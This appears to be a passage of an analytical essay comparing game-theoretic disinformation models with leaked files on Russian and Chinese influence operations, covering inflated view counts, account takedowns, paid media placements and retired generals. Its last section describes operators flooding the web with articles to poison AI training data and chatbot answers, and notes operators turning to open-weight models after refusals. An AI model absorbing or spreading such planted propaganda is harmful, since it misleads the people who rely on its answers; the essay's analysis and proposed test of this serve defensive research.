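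Some of the operations in the leaked files took place offline. In September 2025, a group of men left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. A Serbian court later convicted three men and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. The files include a report on the operation with photographs taken beforehand. But many of the files have no named author, so it isn't always clear whether the SDA or the Russian presidential administration planned the operations they describe.

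A model that measures only average opinion would miss a campaign that pushes two halves of a population equally far apart. If one half moves from 40 to 30 on some scale and the other from 60 to 70, the average is still 50. Some models do measure polarisation, and Stewart and colleagues' voting bots were much better at causing deadlock than at winning votes. But even a national polarisation score would miss a quarrel between two communities in one city.

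Other campaigns aim to silence critics. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded Chinese law enforcement was running a large, costly and long-lasting campaign of this kind. Its methods included using thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026).

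Campaigners in the standard models can't remove anyone from the network, but they could benefit from doing so. In Mostagir and colleagues' densest network, silencing two of the three people who know the truth would raise everyone else's belief in the falsehood from 25% to 50%, even with no additional disinformation.

### Contractors who report their own success

A Nash equilibrium is a sensible prediction if players can see what works, but a government that hires a contractor often sees only the contractor's report.

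The SDA ends its report on the pigs' heads with a long list of news articles about them and boasts of wide coverage. Other files claim more than ten million views for a false story that Armenia's prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille, and 86 million for one that President Zelenskyy had bought his mother a flat in Dubai. Neither number measures how many people believed the story, and some of the views probably came from people reading or sharing a rebuttal. Peruchon and colleagues found that the Company's staff took credit for other organisations' achievements and glossed over their own failures.

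Contractors with such incentives will spend money on whatever looks good in a report. Suppose $1,000 buys either 100,000 automated views or 500 attentive readers. A campaigner in a model would choose the readers, but a contractor whose client counts views would buy the automated ones. EEAS found that Doppelgänger, the SDA's campaign of fake news sites that imitate outlets such as *Der Spiegel*, had inflated its view counts in this way without attracting real engagement.

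Defenders can unintentionally help a disinformation campaign. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied more than 3,000 leaked SDA documents and concluded that people had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the SDA had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. The historian Thomas Rid, who has also examined leaked SDA files, told Lawfare that anxious Western coverage gave the campaign its biggest boost. In one leaked message, visibility is a goal in itself, because a Russia that seems to be running campaigns everywhere looks like a superpower.

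The EEAS still considers public exposure one of its main tools because it warns audiences and can deter advertisers and business partners. The effect may depend on what a report contains. Explaining how a forgery works helps readers, but repeating the operator's own view counts mainly helps the operator.

### Unknown networks

Kempe and colleagues' greedy method and most of the games that followed it require a complete map of who listens to whom, which real operators rarely seem to have. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) describes how the SDA spread Doppelgänger through Meta's advertising system. The SDA didn't need a map because an advertiser can describe the audience it wants and let the platform find the people. Wilder and Vorobeychik's election game, in which an attacker picks channels instead of individuals, is closer to this kind of targeting than the seeding games are.

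The IRA's results also suggest that it couldn't predict which of its accounts would succeed. In Eady and colleagues' data, 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in people's timelines. An operator who knew the network could have concentrated on those accounts from the start, although some of the others may have existed only to boost them.

AI may make targeting even less important. EEAS observes that operators now use it to circulate a steady stream of content, often without a clearly defined audience. If each extra message costs almost nothing, there is little reason to pay for more precise targeting. Operators still track influential people, however. One SDA project for 2026 is a database for monitoring nearly 10,000 accounts of opinion leaders, and another follows the 100 most prominent voices of the French opposition.

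### Accounts that disappear

A stubborn agent in an averaging model repeats its message forever, but in practice platforms close accounts and governments act against the infrastructure behind them. RFE/RL reported in 2024 that US authorities had seized 32 internet domains linked to Doppelgänger. In 2025, European police arrested seven people and dismantled a service that had been used to create 49 million fake accounts, which served many kinds of crime as well as manipulation.

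Account removal matters most for results that require a long campaign. In the earlier three-person example without anchors, the campaigner with a tiny budget needed about 140 rounds to move average opinion halfway to its goal. If a platform closes the campaigner's account after 30 rounds, average opinion has moved only about 14% of the way. With anchors, even this shift would fade.

Operators expect these losses. The Chinese contractors in OpenAI's report on data centres wrote about keeping backup accounts and running accounts separately so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. If an operator creates ten accounts a month and platforms remove a fifth of its accounts every month, the total settles at 50, where removals equal new accounts. Doubling the removal rate or halving the creation rate would halve that total, but AI has made accounts cheaper to create. AI can't easily replace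 a removed account's audience, though, because a new account starts with no followers.

Some operators rent fake accounts instead of running their own. The EEAS found a single network of fake X accounts that amplified both Operation Overload, which is aligned with Russia, and Spamouflage, which is aligned with China. Neither campaign seems to own the network. In the game-theoretic models, rivals compete for people's attention with separate budgets, but these two campaigns apparently bought from the same supplier, so closing it down would hurt both.

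Chatbot refusals also have limits. OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident or help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. But OpenAI also reports that China's "cyber special operations" favour Chinese open-weight models, which operators run on their own computers, so no company can cut off their access.

### Mass media and domestic elites

Most models contain campaigners and ordinary people but no newspapers, broadcasters or politicians with aims of their own, so they can greatly exaggerate a campaign's influence. In the last month of the 2016 race, an average respondent could have seen 145 posts a day from the IRA, news media and politicians, of which 4 (2.8%) came from the IRA. Suppose people weight each source by its number of posts, the media and politicians average 50 on a 100-point scale, and the IRA argues for 100. Opinion then settles at 51.4,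 whereas in a model without the media and politicians it would settle at 100.

Some operators try to get their messages into the media. The Company often spent more than $300,000 a month on placing articles, about 40% of its average monthly budget. It paid up to $600 for an article in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for one about Libya. Readers don't know who paid for such an article, and they may trust the newspaper far more than a new account on X. Russia also funds media openly. The EEAS reports that Russia's 2026 budget for state-controlled media is about €1.56 billion, well over a hundred times what the Company spent in a year.

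The SDA's files also describe attempts to spread messages through retired Western generals. In one chat, an official wrote that a statement from a French general was ready, saying that Russia was winning and peace would come on its terms. A few months later, the Russian state news agency TASS published an interview in which the general predicted much the same. He may simply have believed it, and operators have an incentive to claim credit with their funders for statements that people would have made anyway.

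Domestic politicians are hard to fit into these models for the same reason. If a politician repeats a foreign operator's story because it suits their own campaign, the operator gains a large audience without paying for it, but has changed very little if the politician would otherwise have found a similar story elsewhere. Laine and Morozova (2024) reported from an earlier leak that the SDA had supported far-right parties in that year's European Parliament elections. Those parties had their own supporters and messages, so their results are almost useless for measuring the SDA's contribution.

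### Writing for search engines and chatbots

In every model discussed so far, messages go to people, but some operators now seem to write for AI systems. The EEAS suspects Portal Kombat of flooding the internet with low-quality articles in many languages so that AI developers will include them in their training data. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) reports that the SDA planned a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to shape what people and chatbots understand about politics. Laine and colleagues describe a related SDA project aimed at Germany, a "self-filling knowledge base" that already held more than 200,000 pages.

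This would explain why someone would publish 10,000 articles a day that few people read. It would also make the International Burke Institute more useful than we would expect from its view counts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Real scholarship might make the site look reliable to a search engine, and the site also publishes a "sovereignty index" that flatters Russia.

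A modeller could represent a chatbot as one person with millions of listeners. How easily an operator could mislead it would depend on how it weighs its sources. A chatbot that treats every page as separate, honest evidence would behave like the credulous readers in Mostagir and colleagues' model, and an operator might mislead it just by publishing enough pages. A chatbot whose developers discount known propaganda sites would be closer to the citizens in Sonin's model, who know that the news is slanted.

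Page counts and project plans don't show that any chatbot's answers have changed, and the SDA has an incentive to oversell this idea to its clients, as it did with earlier ideas. The idea would be easier to test than most claims about propaganda, because researchers could ask a chatbot the same political questions with and without access to these sites and compare the answers.
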